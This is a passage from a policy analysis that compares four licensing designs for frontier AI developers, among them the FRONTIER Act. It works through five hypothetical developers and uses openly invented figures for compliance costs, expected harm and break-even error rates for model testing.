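| C | Full duties: **unneeded burden** | Very large tier: **unneeded burden** | Light duties | Full duties at first (**unneeded burden**), then the floor |
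| D | No license: **false low** | No license: **false low** | No license: **false low** | No license: **false low** |
| E, if inherited compute counts | Full duties: **unneeded burden** | Lowest tier: small **unneeded burden** | Light duties: small **unneeded burden** | Full duties at first, then the floor: **unneeded burden** |
| E, if it does not count | No license | No license | No license | No license |

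**Developer A** has full duties under every design except capability tiers, where it keeps light duties because its tests were inconclusive and heavier duties require a positive finding. Under the default design, the same test result leaves A with full duties because it cannot get relief while the doubt remains.

Under the FRONTIER Act, A's size puts it in the top tier whatever the tests find, and that tier's rules offer some ways to deal with the doubt. The bill, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time, for example after a major change to a model. A's IVO would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who considers the bill the most promising proposal so far, values its flexibility,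 as it leaves detailed technical judgement to IVOs instead of writing standards into law.

**Developer B** gets none of that flexibility, although its model is comparable. Its low revenue leaves it in the lowest tier, without an IVO, despite its heavy spending. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but would have few ways to learn of the danger. B's employees could raise an alarm, because the bill lets members of the public report safety incidents in confidence. Capability tiers would also leave B with light duties, but because its test results, like A's, are inconclusive.

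Unlike B, **Developer C** is one of the largest developers by revenue but does not have one of the most advanced models. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte describes the bill as focusing on "the largest developers and most advanced models". The Act counts all of C's revenue, including revenue from products unrelated to AI.

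C's IVO could ease the burden a little by reporting only every six months, because the bill lets it match its schedule to the risks it sees. C might struggle to argue that free models already give the same help, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if it is publicly accessible from "a source other than a foundation model".

Capability tiers place C correctly from the start, while the default design holds C to full duties until it proves that it qualifies for the floor. If full duties cost $25 million a year more than the floor and the decision takes three months, waiting would cost C about $6 million.

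### Why D escapes all four designs

D's model would have been at the frontier a year ago, when reaching that level took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, so D needed only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is below the entry threshold, and the duties above it therefore make no difference to D.

D earns and spends enough for the FRONTIER Act's middle tier, but only developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP can belong to any tier. The Under Secretary has no power to lower that threshold.

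Capability tiers would miss D, because this design tests only licensees and D is below the licensing threshold. A test would probably show that D's model is as good as last year's best. To find D, the law would have to make developers below the threshold run tests too, which amounts to a second, lower threshold.

A 10²⁵ FLOP entry threshold would catch D, but it would also add many more licensees. It would soon miss equally capable models, because at the same sixfold rate, in less than five months another developer could match D's model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting a teacher model's compute would help only if D had used distillation, not if it had found a better training method.

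### Why E depends on one sentence

E needs a license if the law counts inherited compute, but not if the law counts only what E added or requires a minimum amount of new compute.

The FRONTIER Act can be read either way on whether E is a frontier developer. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan suggests that E's model is a frontier model, because the original training run counts. But a frontier developer is a company that "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model, and E could argue that it only adjusted a model another company had trained.

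The answer affects emergency powers as well as routine duties. If the Secretary suspended the original open-weight model, the order would by default cover fine-tuned versions, including E's. It would bind the original developer, its affiliates and its successors, but it would bind an outsider like E only if E knew of the order and acted in concert with one of them. A firm that had downloaded the weights months earlier might say it was acting alone. If E was not a frontier developer, the bill would not let the Secretary issue an order against it directly. A drafter should therefore specify who is bound when the weights are already public, separately from who needs a license.

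Applying routine duties to E does little good. Strict weight security would make E guard a copy of something that anyone can download. Full duties would cost $30 million a year, six times E's annual revenue of $5 million, so E would probably drop the product. Even a $5 million common floor would take all of that revenue. The FRONTIER Act's lowest tier is much cheaper for such a firm.

Exempting every light fine-tune is risky too, because another small company could use the same amount of compute to train the open-weight model on attack code. Any rule based on compute would treat that company like E. A better rule would exempt small modifications unless they target a listed danger or remove safeguards.

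### If the tests were better or worse

A few more invented figures put the comparison in dollars. Full duties cost $30 million a year, the common floor costs $5 million, and light duties and the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier cost $1 million each. Putting a dangerous model under light duties adds $5 billion of expected harm a year, putting it under the common floor adds $500 million, and putting it under full duties adds none.

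The table gives the yearly total of compliance costs and extra harm for A, B and C. It leaves out D, whose extra harm is the same $5 billion under every design, and E, whose cost depends on the counting rule. All totals are for the case where C's tests are correct and C has already obtained its relief.

| What tests find at A and B | Uniform duties | FRONTIER Act tiers | Capability tiers | Floor with top tier by default |
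|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing conclusive | $90 million | $5.06 billion | $10 billion | $65 million |
| The danger | $90 million | $5.06 billion | $61 million | $65 million |
| No danger (wrongly) | $90 million | $5.06 billion | $10 billion | $1.02 billion |

Better tests help capability tiers most. Once evaluators can demonstrate the danger, A and B move to a higher tier and the total falls from $10 billion to $61 million, the lowest in the table. That is only $4 million less than under the default design, because C has light duties instead of the common floor.

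Less reliable tests strengthen the case for uniform duties. If evaluators confidently clear A and B by mistake, both developers get relief under the default design. The common floor limits the extra harm to $1 billion in total, a tenth of the harm under capability tiers, but that still far exceeds the savings from relief.

With two dangerous models, the default design beats uniform duties only if testers have less than about a 2.6% chance of wrongly clearing each one. Moving C to the floor saves $25 million, while each dangerous model wrongly cleared causes a net loss of $475 million ($500 million of added harm minus $25 million saved). The break-even error rate is therefore 25 ÷ 950. For capability tiers it is about 0.3%, and an inconclusive test counts as an error under that design.

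These figures overstate how well uniform duties and the FRONTIER Act perform, because the totals for those two designs do not change with the quality of the tests. In practice, an IVO or regulator that underestimated a model might also accept safeguards that were too weak for it.

### If compliance were cheaper or more expensive

The last two columns cover cases where every compliance cost falls to a tenth or rises tenfold while the harms stay the same. They show how often testers could miss the danger at A and B before uniform duties became the better choice.

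| Cost of full duties | Cost of the floor | Limit for the default design | Limit for capability tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $0.5 million | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| $30 million | $5 million | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| $300 million | $50 million | 50% | 3% |

Low compliance costs favour uniform duties, because relief for C would save only $2.5 million a year, while a single mistake could cost 200 times as much. If AI takes over much of the paperwork, the case for relief from paperwork duties weakens.

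Expensive compliance favours both designs that relieve C, especially the one with a floor. The limit is 50% in this case because full duties would cost $250 million more than the floor to prevent $500 million of harm, so even a correct decision to impose them would have a fairly small benefit. It does not mean that a regulator could accept tests no better than a coin toss.

Even at a cost of $300 million a year, leaving B in the lowest tier, as the FRONTIER Act does, would save $290 million, far less than the $5 billion of expected harm it would add. For C, the original $30 million is 0.6% of yearly AI spending, so relief would save money but hardly affect whether C can compete. Cost is a much more serious problem for E.

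### How much depends on the choice of cases

This section includes each of the five developers because at least two designs treat it differently or because all four miss it. The five are therefore not a sample of the industry, and counting the errors in the placement table cannot show which design is best. If all five were like A, for example, only capability tiers would look bad.

The FRONTIER Act's $5.06 billion total comes almost entirely from B. Without B, the Act and uniform duties would cost the same $60 million for A and C. A drafter therefore needs to find out whether any companies spend billions while earning almost nothing, or are likely to, before giving the $5.06 billion figure much weight.

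The mix also changes how accurate the tests must be. With the original costs, relief under the default design is worthwhile when:

chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model < (25 × harmless licensees) ÷ (475 × dangerous licensees)

The limit rises from 2.6% to 26% if there are ten companies like C and two dangerous ones. If there are no companies like C, relief saves nothing worthwhile, and uniform duties do at least as well.

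The example also assumes that the developers don't respond to the law, but real ones would. C might cut its AI spending below $10 billion to leave the top tier, and A might choose tests that are unlikely to give a clear result if capability tiers were more lenient when results were uncertain. The dollar figures don't account for such responses, and the harm estimates behind them are guesses. If exempting B added $20 million of expected harm instead of $5 billion, the revenue test would save money.
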